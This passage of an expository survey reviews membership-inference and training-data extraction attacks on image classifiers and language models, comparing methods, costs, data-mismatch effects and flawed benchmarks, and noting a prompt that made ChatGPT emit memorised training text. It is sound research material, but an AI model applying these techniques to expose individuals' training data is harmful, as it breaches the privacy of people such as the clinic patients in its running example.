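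Training the regression model took about 30 minutes of graphics processor time for each CIFAR dataset and 16 hours for ImageNet, or 4 and 128 hours including the search for good training settings. Zarifzadeh and colleagues criticise the amount of computation this search needs and note that the attacker can't strengthen the attack by adding more shadow models. In their ImageNet test, at an FPR of 0.01%, quantile regression and RMIA with a single shadow model each found only 0.06% of members.

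### Imitating the target

Ordinary shadow models show how models in general respond to a record, but they may differ from the target in many ways unrelated to membership. Du and colleagues reduce these differences by training the attacker's models to imitate the target, much as in model extraction.

The attacker sends the auxiliary examples to the target and trains a model to reproduce the target's scores, with extra weight on the correct class and the most likely wrong one. The record being tested is probably not among these examples, so the new model imitates the target as it would be without that record. The attacker saves a copy as an "out" model, then makes an "in" model by continuing the training on 100 auxiliary examples from each class, chosen because the target already has a low loss on them. The "in" model's scores on these examples serve as a proxy for the score it would give the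 record if it had been trained on it.

After repeating this ten times, the attacker compares the target's score *s* with the average "out" and "in" scores:

(*s* − *s*out)² − (*s* − *s*in)².

With the applicant's scores, this gives (5 − 3)² − (5 − 5)² = 4. If both standard deviations are 1, half of this value is the logarithm of LiRA's likelihood ratio, so the two methods agree. Leaving out the standard deviations is one reason ten imitations can be enough.

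Du and colleagues compared offline attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their attack found 3.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 7.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.9% and 2.7% for LiRA. Their attack took 6.7 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 142 for LiRA and 80 for RMIA. The RMIA figure must be for a version with many shadow models, so it doesn't show RMIA's shortest running time. Training two shadow models would take just over an hour at LiRA's average of about 33 minutes per model.

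In the same tests, RMIA did slightly worse than LiRA on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100, a much less favourable result than Zarifzadeh and colleagues had reported. Each group found its own method performed best on at least some datasets, so the ranking of the newer attacks is uncertain.

### What the attacker saves and what it costs

In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025) still use shadow models but train many of them together, as overlapping paths through one large network. They first tried to double the number of shadow models with little extra computation by deleting random connections from existing ones, but the extra models helped little. The best attacks used shadow models that behaved like the target, varied among themselves and each had a different training set, so an attacker can't make up for too little data by copying models.

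*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require training any models. To judge whether the target model's score for a picture of a dog is suspiciously high, the attacker compares it with the target's scores for similar dog pictures outside its training data. The attacker can find these in an existing collection or make them by altering the original picture with an image generator. If a picture is too similar, however, the target may give it a similar score even though it wasn't trained on it, which hides the difference the attacker is looking for.

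Rita and colleagues report that this recovers much of the advantage of attacks with shadow models. Their tests favoured the attacker because they deliberately mislabelled the images under investigation, which makes memorisation easier to detect. For generated pictures, they also report the best result from a range of generator settings. A real attacker wouldn't know which setting worked best without already knowing which images were members.

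The table compares what each method needs. All of them normally assume that the auxiliary data comes from the target's training distribution.

| Method | Auxiliary data | Models to train | Inputs sent to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues' attack | Enough to train the shadow models | 10 to 100 | The record |
| Offline LiRA | Enough to train the shadow models | Preferably 64 or more | The record, in up to 18 versions |
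| RMIA | Enough for at least one shadow model, plus a few hundred non-members | One or more | The record and the non-members |
| Quantile regression | Many non-members | One, plus trial runs | The record and all the non-members |
| Imitation | Enough to imitate the target | Ten | The record and the auxiliary data |
| Similar examples | Close matches for each record, or a generator | None | The record and its matches |

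The methods that need less computing mostly query the target more. An attacker who uses offline LiRA can do all the training before contacting the clinic's model and then send it only one record, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary doctor's query. With quantile regression or imitation, the attacker may have to send tens of thousands of inputs first. The attacker learns about only one target from those queries, whereas shadow models can be reused against other models trained in a similar way on similar data. RMIA is a compromise for an attacker who can train a few shadow models and send a few hundred queries.

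## How much does membership inference lose when the data do not match?

Most experiments on membership inference split one dataset between the victim and the attacker, so the attacker's data match the victim's almost perfectly. The formal definition that Carlini and colleagues use also lets the attacker draw fresh examples from the training distribution. The employer who wants to know whether a job applicant attended the addiction clinic would not have such closely matched data. They might find a public health survey or a general hospital's records, in which few people have an alcohol addiction.

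Researchers disagree about how much mismatched data weakens membership inference. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) argue in *ImpMIA* that the strongest attacks rely on assumptions, including matching data, that "rarely hold" in real settings. If they are right, laboratory results overstate the threat. He, Li and colleagues, however, attacked models almost equally well with matched and mismatched data. They conclude that the assumption of a shared distribution is unnecessary and that people underestimate the threat.

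### How a mismatch causes errors

In the earlier example, models trained without the applicant's record gave it an average score of 3, and models trained with it gave it an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An employer who accepts a 5% false positive rate would set the threshold at 4.645, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the non-member average. If the applicant is a patient, the attack then has about a 64% chance of detecting that.

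But the employer has to estimate the non-member average from shadow models. If the auxiliary dataset contains few people like the applicant, the shadow models may be less sure about the record, and the estimate may be 2. The threshold drops to 3.645, and a non-member now has about a 26% chance of exceeding it. If the auxiliary data instead make such records look easier than they are, the estimate may be 4. The threshold rises to 5.645, and the chance of catching a member falls to 26%.

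The table gives the results of both errors, for an attacker aiming at a 5% false positive rate and for one aiming at 0.1%.

| Estimated non-member average | Aiming at 5%: actual FPR | Aiming at 5%: TPR | Aiming at 0.1%: actual FPR | Aiming at 0.1%: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (too low) | 26% | 91% | 1.8% | 46% |
| 3 (correct) | 5% | 64% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 4 (too high) | 0.4% | 26% | 0.002% | 1.8% |

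The same underestimate raises the false positive rate to about 5 times what the attacker intended at the looser setting and 18 times at the stricter one.

Published results understate this damage. Researchers know which records are members, so after running an attack they can pick whichever threshold gives the false positive rate they want to report. If every estimate is too low by 1, they pick a threshold that is 1 higher and report the same true positive rate as with perfect data. A real attacker doesn't know which records are members and can't make this correction so easily.

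Uneven errors appear in published results. Suppose the shadow models estimate 2 for half the records and 4 for the other half, when the right answer is 3 for all of them. With a threshold that gives 5% false positives overall, the attack would find about 43% of members, compared with 64% if the estimates were correct. Non-members whose estimates are too low look like members, and raising the threshold to exclude them also excludes many real members.

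### Attacks that survived a poor match

*ML-Leaks* includes an attack that does not need similar data. It uses only a model's three highest scores, so the attacker can train one shadow model on any available dataset, even one whose classes are unrelated to the target's.

The researchers tried this with many pairs of datasets. The datasets included 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups, and a record of where users of the social network Foursquare had checked in. Half the test records were members of the victim model's training data. The last two rows of the table are for models that the researchers trained through Google's cloud service.

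| Shadow model's data | Target's data | Precision / recall | Precision / recall with matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | CIFAR-100 images | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Photographs of faces | CIFAR-100 images | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Shopping histories, 10 classes | Newsgroup messages | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| Check-ins | Shopping histories, 100 classes | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
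| Shopping histories, 100 classes | Check-ins | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.86 |

A shadow model trained only on text was therefore almost as useful against an image classifier as one trained on matching images. To see why, the researchers plotted the three scores for members and non-members from both datasets. The members of the two datasets clustered together, as did the non-members, so one boundary could separate members from non-members in both.

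The method failed when handwritten digits were paired with shopping histories with 10 classes, and the plot for that pair showed no clear clusters. It also lost about ten points of precision and recall when the researchers used check-ins to attack the shopping model on Google's service.

He, Li and colleagues also found little or no loss. Their attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier was right 98.3% of the time when they trained the shadow models on WildCIFAR100, their set of pictures from Naver, and 98.2% of the time when they used real CIFAR-100 images. In another test, accuracy was 95.8% with scene photographs from Place80 and 96.0% with matched data.

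### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Results are less favourable to the attacker in tests that look for confident claims that a record was in the training data. Several of these tests use CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object, so researchers can train the target on one part and give the attacker the other.

Carlini and colleagues used CINIC-10 to separate two advantages that attackers in lab experiments usually have. They trained a target and 128 shadow models on 50,000 images each and compared three attackers using offline LiRA. The first drew shadow data from the whole collection, including images the target might have trained on. The second used the same collection but excluded the target's training images. The third had only ImageNet images, while the target had trained on CIFAR-10.

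The first two attackers did equally well, while the third had a lower TPR at low false positive rates.

The third attacker did much better on another measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that an attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. This result surprised Carlini and colleagues, who left it for others to explain.

*Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test of a different attack. The attacker trains a copy of the target model on the target's answers and saves the copy after each pass through the data. The attacker then measures how the loss on a record changes from one saved version to the next. Non-members with a low final loss tend to be easy examples whose loss is already low early on, whereas the loss on members falls more gradually.

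With matched data from CINIC-10, this attack found 5.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It was weaker in most cases when the target trained on the CIFAR-10 part and the attacker had only the ImageNet part. Liu and colleagues say this is because the shadow model learns a somewhat different task from the target, and because the copy, trained on unfamiliar pictures, no longer follows the path the target took during training.

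This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mismatched data, because the target's training data changed along with the attacker's. In *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained the target on CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker the same number of images in both conditions. Their attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell noticeably when the attacker had to use ImageNet images, but its average accuracy remained higher than that of most rival attacks using matched data.

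The mismatch in all three experiments was fairly mild, since both sources contain small pictures of the same ten kinds of object. An employer who trains shadow models on a general health survey to attack an addiction clinic's model could easily face a larger mismatch.

### Removing the assumptions one at a time

Golbari and colleagues measured how much each of the attacker's usual advantages helps. They began with an attacker who knows how the victim trained the target model, has data from the same distribution as the victim's, and knows that half the candidate records are members. They then removed each advantage separately, and finally all three together.

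In the test without matching data, the attacker received 50,000 candidate images, 30,000 from the target's distribution and 20,000 from another dataset. The target had trained on 25,000 of the 30,000. The attacker couldn't tell the two groups apart and trained shadow models on random halves of the mixture. In the test without knowledge of the training method, the attacker guessed the method wrongly. For example, its shadow models went through their data 100 times, while the target had gone through its data 400 times.

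Golbari and colleagues tested LiRA and RMIA with 256 shadow models. They also tested Attack-R, an older method that compares the target's loss on a record with shadow models' losses on the same record. Their own attack, ImpMIA, uses no shadow models but requires the target's weights. It relies on a theory that training leaves a network's weights close to a weighted sum of contributions from individual training examples. The attacker calculates what each candidate record would contribute and finds the combination that best reproduces the weights. Candidates with a large share in that combination are probably members.

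The table shows the TPR at a false positive rate of 0.01% on CINIC-10.

| What the attacker lacks | LiRA | Attack-R | RMIA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 4.62% | 0.24% | 3.67% |
| The training method | 5.81% | 1.62% | 0.92% | 3.67% |
| Matching data | 3.73% | 3.27% | 0.28% | 3.28% |
| The share of members | 5.70% | 2.42% | 0.34% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 0.31% | 0.15% | 5.32% |

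Mismatched data reduced LiRA's true positive rate (TPR) the most, by about half. Not knowing the training method or the share of members each reduced it by about a quarter. A wrong guess about the network's design alone may lower it even less. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 using shadow models of other sizes from the same family, the TPR at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell only from 5% to 4%.

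Attack-R's performance fell more when the attacker didn't know the training method than when the data didn't match, so which matters more depends on the attack. RMIA's initial performance was too low for changes in it to mean much. Golbari and colleagues note that RMIA performed worse than in its original paper and suggest that their different training setup may be why.

These figures are also imprecise. With 25,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.01% allows only two or three false positives, so a few unusual images can change the result, although the researchers averaged over five targets. The size of the candidate pool also affects the results. ImpMIA doesn't use the share of members in the pool, yet its TPR rose when the attacker no longer knew that share. Golbari and colleagues suggest that this happened because the pool had grown from 50,000 images to 80,000.

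The LiRA attacker in this test still had an advantage over the employer, because the mixture contained all of the target's training images and thousands of others from the same distribution. ImpMIA's good results also depend on having such a pool, so the attack suits someone who has downloaded both an open model and a public collection that includes much of the model's training data.

### Why the findings differ

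Researchers disagree partly because they define success differently. When the attacker in *ML-Leaks* used newsgroup messages against the image classifier, a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93 meant that about 6% of non-members were wrongly labelled as members, 60 times the 0.1% limit that Carlini and colleagues recommend. He, Li and colleagues likewise relied mainly on average accuracy. Neither result shows whether the attack could identify anyone with high confidence using mismatched data.

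A mismatch can stop an attack from identifying any members at a low false positive rate while barely changing its AUC. Suppose unfamiliar data lead the attacker to score 0.2% of non-members higher than any member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack then finds no members, because its highest-scoring records are all non-members. But the AUC falls by at most 0.002, since the other 99.8% of non-members are ranked as before. This example shows how the two measures can differ, but it doesn't explain why Carlini and colleagues saw the AUC rise.

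The target models also differed in how much they overfitted. He, Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifiers were right on every training image but on only about 32% of new ones. An attack that guesses a record is a member whenever such a model classifies it correctly needs no auxiliary data, and it was right 83.8% of the time. The CIFAR-100 target in ML-Leaks was similarly overfitted, with accuracy 78 percentage points higher on training images than on new ones. The gap was 8 points for the CIFAR-10 model that Carlini and colleagues used to illustrate their method.

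He, Li and colleagues also trained targets on randomly altered versions of each image, a common way to reduce overfitting. Even with matched data and an attack adapted to these alterations, attack accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 71.0%, from about 97.5% against ordinary targets. The team tested mismatched data only against ordinary targets, so those tests don't show how well an attack using WildCIFAR100 would work against targets trained on altered images.

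The attacks also use different signals. ML-Leaks relies on high confidence, a general sign of membership that an attacker can learn to recognize from nearly any overfitted model. LiRA and similar attacks adjust for how difficult each record is, and estimating that difficulty requires shadow models trained on enough similar records.

Misjudging how hard a record is to predict can make evidence against membership look like evidence for it. Suppose someone who never attended the clinic has unusual measurements, and the clinic's model gives the correct answer for them a score of only 0.2, a loss of about 1.6. Shadow models trained on unsuitable data might give it 0.001, a loss of about 6.9. The clinic's model has a much lower loss than they do, so it seems to have trained on the person's record. But it got the answer wrong, which it would rarely do for a record it had trained on.

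Even with matched data, He, Yang and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty made many non-members look much more like members, including about half of those on which a CIFAR-10 target had a loss above 1. Their attack therefore gives its final classifier both the adjusted score and the target's original loss, so the classifier can reject records on which the target has a high loss, even if comparison with the shadow models makes them look like members.

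An attacker with poorly matched data can still use the general sign of membership, but it works best on badly overfitted models and wrongly identifies many records as members. Adjusting for each record's difficulty can make the results more reliable, but only if the attacker's data are good enough to estimate that difficulty.

### Can an attacker tell that the data match badly?

An attacker can roughly check whether the auxiliary data resemble the target's training data by comparing the accuracy of the target and the shadow models on auxiliary examples that none of them trained on. If the shadow models classify 90% of these correctly and the target only 70%, the two datasets probably differ, although a difference in the models' designs could also cause the gap.

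A better check requires records the employer knows are non-members, such as health checks done after the clinic trained its model. The employer sends these to the clinic's model and compares the scores with the shadow models' estimates. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference over 100 records would usually be accurate to within about 0.2. The employer would therefore notice an error of 1 in every estimate and could correct the threshold.

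This check would be less useful if the shadow models' estimates were too low for half the records and too high for the other half, because the errors would cancel in the average. The differences would still be more spread out than expected, so a careful employer might realise that something was wrong, but wouldn't know whether the estimate for the applicant was too high or too low.

Checking a strict false positive rate also takes many more records. With 1,000 known non-members, an attacker aiming for a 0.1% rate expects one false positive. If the true rate is 0.3%, they expect three, but three could easily occur by chance even if the true rate were 0.1%. The known non-members must also resemble the people under investigation. Records from a later period may differ for reasons unrelated to membership, a problem that has affected tests on language models.

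*ML-Leaks* tested another attack, which labels a record a member if the target's highest score for it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold without collecting real non-members, the researchers sent the target 1,000 random inputs, such as images made of random pixels, and treated them as non-members. A threshold exceeded by a tenth of these inputs worked well for most datasets, including CIFAR-100, but poorly for shopping histories with 10 classes. Random pixels reveal little about how the target scores a real photograph it wasn't trained on. The researchers suggested collecting real news articles or personal records from the internet instead, but left this for future work.

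All these checks require queries, so an employer who used offline LiRA to avoid attention would lose some of that secrecy. The attacker also can't use them to measure how many members the attack misses, because that requires a set of confirmed members. A former patient could test their own record, but one person's result gives little evidence about the rest. The clinic has lists of both members and non-members, so it can measure the attack's success directly.

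## Does public text reveal what a language model was trained on?

An attacker can test whether a passage of text, such as a clinic's letter to a patient, was in a language model's training data. Authors who suspect a company used their books without permission are interested in the same methods. The model's loss on a passage is the average of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it.

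Membership in the training data is harder to detect for language models than it was for image classifiers, even though language models learn largely from web pages that anyone can download. Developers train them on up to trillions of tokens, usually in about one pass, whereas the image classifiers in one of the earlier tests made 400 passes over their training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of both the amount of data and the number of passes. Attacks on most of the models followed through training worked best early in training and weakened as the models processed more text. On another family of models, attacks became steadily more successful as the number of passes increased.

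Texts also repeat one another. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in passages that the developers had held out of training also occurred in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 39.3% for scientific papers from arXiv and 76.9% for computer code from GitHub. A model may therefore predict a held-out passage well because its training data contained many of the same sequences.

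The opposite problem arises when someone slightly edits a training passage. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each of a set of training passages. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary non-members, their attack flagged fewer than 1% of the edited passages. This is correct by the strict definition, because the edited passages were not in the training data. But the exact wording doesn't matter to an attacker who wants to know about, say, a product launch in the second quarter.

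LiRA works best with 64 or more shadow models, but training even one large language model is too expensive for most attackers. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that shadow data with the right distribution is difficult to construct at this scale.

### Comparing the target with another model

A cheaper attack uses a reference model, an existing language model that somebody else trained on similar text. The attacker subtracts its loss from the target's:

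score = *L*target(*x*) − *L*reference(*x*).

Suppose the target has a loss of 2.0 on a page of a novel and the reference model has a loss of 2.6. The score of −0.6 suggests that the target has learned information about this page that language models generally lack. Both models might have a loss of 0.5 on a famous nursery rhyme, and the resulting score of zero gives no sign of membership.

Other attacks need only the target model. They may divide its loss on a passage by the passage's compressed size, compare that loss with the loss on slightly altered versions of the passage, or look only at the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

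Duan and colleagues tested five such attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside a random test portion, which supplied the non-members. The table shows the AUC for the model with 12 billion parameters, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of text | Target's loss alone | With a reference model | With compressed size |
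|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.521 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 |

The reference model helped slightly on everything except code. Most of the reference models that Duan and colleagues tried did poorly, and they found the best one through an experiment that an attacker without confirmed members couldn't run.

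The ideal reference model would be trained on the same kind of text as the target but on different documents. But developers tend to collect everything they can from the web, so their corpora overlap. If the reference model was also trained on the page from the novel, its loss on that page falls too, which shrinks the difference in loss that the attacker is looking for.

### Test sets that gave away the answer

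Other researchers had reported much better results, with AUCs of up to 0.88. Most developers don't publish a random held-out portion of their training data, so these researchers built their own test sets after the models came out. They took members from sources the developer had probably used and non-members from material published after training ended. In WikiMIA, for example, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later.

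When Duan and colleagues replaced the held-out Wikipedia passages with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the AUC of the reference-model attack on the same Pythia model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The newer articles shared only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, so the attack could have been detecting new subjects and vocabulary.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) went further by testing "blind" attacks, which don't use the model at all. One finds the latest date mentioned in a passage and calls the passage a member if that date is early enough. Others use part of the test set to learn which words are more common among members, then classify the rest. Blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight test sets in the paper, including the following six.

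| Test set | Measure | Best attack using the model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv: all earlier papers against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv: February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

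On the larger arXiv set, the blind attack labeled papers as training data if they cited nothing from 2022 or later, and it produced no false positives. Even papers from consecutive months differed detectably. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a particular conference.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, found the same fault in test sets from Meeus's own earlier research. That research had matched member and non-member Gutenberg books by original publication date, between 1850 and 1910. A classifier that only counted words still separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and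 last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.889. Volunteers' later uploads contained fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs.

On random samples from the Pile's training and test portions, the same classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. But filtering a random split can make members and non-members distinguishable without the model. When Duan and colleagues removed non-members that shared more than a fifth of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC of the simple loss attack on medical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780. Meeus and colleagues' word counter scored 0.783 on the filtered papers without using the model. On GitHub code, the one source where Duan and colleagues' attacks had seemed to work under milder filtering, the word counter scored 0.679 and the loss attack 0.678.

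Meeus and colleagues also tried five newer attacks on a mildly filtered set without the GitHub code. All had reportedly improved on older methods, but none did significantly better than guessing.

The original attacks may have detected memorisation, but a blind attack's success means that these test sets can't show whether they did. An attacker faces the same difficulty. Recent web pages are the easiest source of text that a model certainly didn't train on, but a threshold set with them may separate old text from new rather than training data from other text. The attacker would then classify nearly every old page as training data, including pages the developer never used.

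### Treating the difference as a confounder

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) applies a solution from medical statistics. If the patients who took a drug were younger than those who didn't, a difference in their health may be due to age. Age is then a confounder, meaning it affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. In membership inference, the treatment is including a text in the training data, the outcome is the attack's score, and the confounder is the difference between old and new text.

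Their correction starts with a classifier much like a blind attack. From the text alone, it estimates the probability *π*(*x*) that a passage is a member. The evaluator then gives each non-member the weight

*π*(*x*) / (1 − *π*(*x*)).

A non-member that looks 80% likely to be a member gets a weight of 4, and one that looks 20% likely gets a weight of 0.25. After weighting, the non-members resemble the members as a group, so any remaining difference in the attack's scores should come from training.

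To check this, Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model on the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. When they used titles from Trump's second term as non-members, a simple loss attack had an AUC above 0.95. With other Biden titles as non-members, its AUC was only about 0.6. The AUC also fell to about 0.6 when they corrected the comparison that used Trump titles. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correction removed most of the attack's apparent success on arXiv papers, medical papers and GitHub code, where filtering had made members and non-members easy to tell apart.

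The method works only if some non-members resemble each kind of member. In WikiMIA, where word counts separate the two groups almost perfectly, very few non-members would look like members. Those few would get very large weights, so the estimate could depend on a handful of pages. The method also doesn't correct for differences that the classifier fails to detect. A new random sample avoids both problems, but usually only the developer can provide one.

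### Running a strong attack anyway

The poor results on random splits could mean either that language models reveal little about membership or that the low-compute attacks are too weak to detect it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to settle this by running an attack that takes much more compute. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. For each experiment, they drew a pool of up to 100 million examples and trained every model on a random half. They then ran the attack, LiRA, with 128 shadow models.

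In the main test, each model was trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio recommended by earlier research on efficient training.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The models revealed some information about their training data, but the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. Adding more shadow models helped little, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Model size had an irregular effect when larger models were also trained on more data. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million examples, the attack identified more members of the training set in larger models.

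Training on the same data repeatedly increased the risk. For a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For the model with 140 million parameters, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

Even the attack's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 examples it rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from random guessing. Changing the order of the training data or the particular target model could also turn a correct prediction about an individual text into a wrong one.

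As in most laboratory tests, the shadow models shared the target's design and data source. Hayes and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit for attacks that use less compute in this setting. This limit may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger and may have been trained on popular texts many times.

### Fine-tuned models are easier targets

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. Suppose the addiction clinic downloads an open language model and fine-tunes it on letters to its patients. The dataset is small and the clinic may train on each letter several times, both of which should make membership easier to detect.

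The attacker can also download the open model that the clinic started from. It is an excellent reference model because it has the same design and general language ability as the fine-tuned model but wasn't trained on the letters. If the fine-tuned model predicts a letter much better than the original does, the attacker has good reason to suspect that the clinic trained on that letter.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack of this kind. The attacker finds the places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong and measures how fine-tuning changed the probabilities there. This requires no training and two runs per passage, one through the fine-tuned model and one through the original, compared with about 42 and 101 runs for two earlier attacks.

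In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attack diffusion language models, which can fill in several hidden tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Their method hides the tokens that the original model predicts with the least confidence, then compares how well the original and fine-tuned models restore them. Across six kinds of text, its AUC averaged 0.902 on one fine-tuned model and 0.942 on another, compared with 0.819 and 0.851 for an earlier attack.

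These figures are much higher than those for pre-trained models, but fine-tuning doesn't always expose the data this much. The attack by Even and colleagues on the Biden titles reached an AUC of only about 0.6, though it used short texts and didn't compare the fine-tuned model with the original. An attack can also have a high AUC but a low TPR at a strict FPR.

To set a threshold, the attacker still needs letters that the clinic didn't use for training. A narrow subject makes similar text easier to recognise and collect, but letters from another clinic would have a different letterhead and different standard phrases, so the attacker could end up detecting the letterhead instead of whether a letter was used for training. The attacker also needs the original model and the probabilities for each token, and many commercial services provide neither.

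### Checking extracted text against a public corpus

In an extraction attack, the attacker gets the model to generate text and then tries to work out which parts are copied from its training data. A name and telephone number in the output may come from a real person's email signature or may be invented. Similar public text can help the attacker tell which, because a long passage that also appears on the web is unlikely to be invented.

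Researchers who extracted text from GPT-2 confirmed about 600 examples by searching Google by hand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check by combining four public collections of training text, the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, into a 9-terabyte corpus. They built a 45-terabyte index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so a computer can look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Building the index and checking all the outputs took three weeks on one large cloud machine.

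Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the corpus exactly. They excluded repetitive strings, such as lists of numbers. To choose the length, they looked for overlaps between RedPajama and news articles written after it was collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

They first tried the attack on models with public training sets, where they could check every match directly, and then on models whose developers had not released the data. They prompted each model with short random fragments of Wikipedia and collected a billion tokens of output. The table shows some of the results for models with undisclosed training sets.

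| Model | Share of output that matched | Distinct 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.135% | 165,628 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0.031% | 38,941 |

The version of ChatGPT available in 2023 seemed safer at first because only 0.02% of its output matched the corpus. Nasr and colleagues then found a kind of prompt that made it depart from its usual conversational style. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained details that also appeared in the corpus. The prompt didn't work on the other commercial models they tested. They told OpenAI about the problem before publishing.

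These counts are lower bounds because the check misses memorised text that isn't in the corpus. Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150, while the automatic check had found 70. More queries would also have produced more passages.

Searching a larger corpus finds more matches, but the corpus's content matters too. A random 200 gigabytes of Nasr and colleagues' 9-terabyte corpus would have been enough to identify slightly under 20% of the passages they found with all of it. They estimated that doubling the full corpus might add another 20%. Yet the 1,080-gigabyte RefinedWeb produced fewer matches for ChatGPT than the 400-gigabyte Pile. They took this as a sign that ChatGPT's training data was more like the Pile, so an attacker may also be able to use the matches to infer which public data the developer used.

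Mistral produced 13 times as many distinct sequences matching the corpus as the Falcon model of the same size. Part of this gap could arise because the corpus resembles Mistral's training data more closely, which complicates comparisons between models. Nasr and colleagues thought the gap was too large for this to explain all of it.

Searching a public corpus can confirm that a model memorised a passage only if the passage is already public. If a model reproduced a private letter that appears nowhere online, the search could not distinguish it from text the model made up. An attacker looking for private text would need another test, such as comparing the model's loss on a passage with the passage's compressed size. Nasr and colleagues report that this comparison can separate memorised passages from others with high precision.

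### Later extraction results

Researchers who already have the text they are looking for can prompt the model with the text's opening. In the common version, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), they supply 50 tokens of a training text and check whether the model continues with exactly the next 50. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) attempted much longer passages, using fourteen books and four commercial models. It recovered two whole books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that Claude generally memorises more than the other models. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also cites near-complete reconstructions of some books from models with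 public weights.

Extraction and membership attacks can expose different texts, so these results need not conflict with the weakness of membership attacks. A famous book found all over the web is a very different target from an ordinary page that a model has seen once. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members that LiRA had identified most confidently, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

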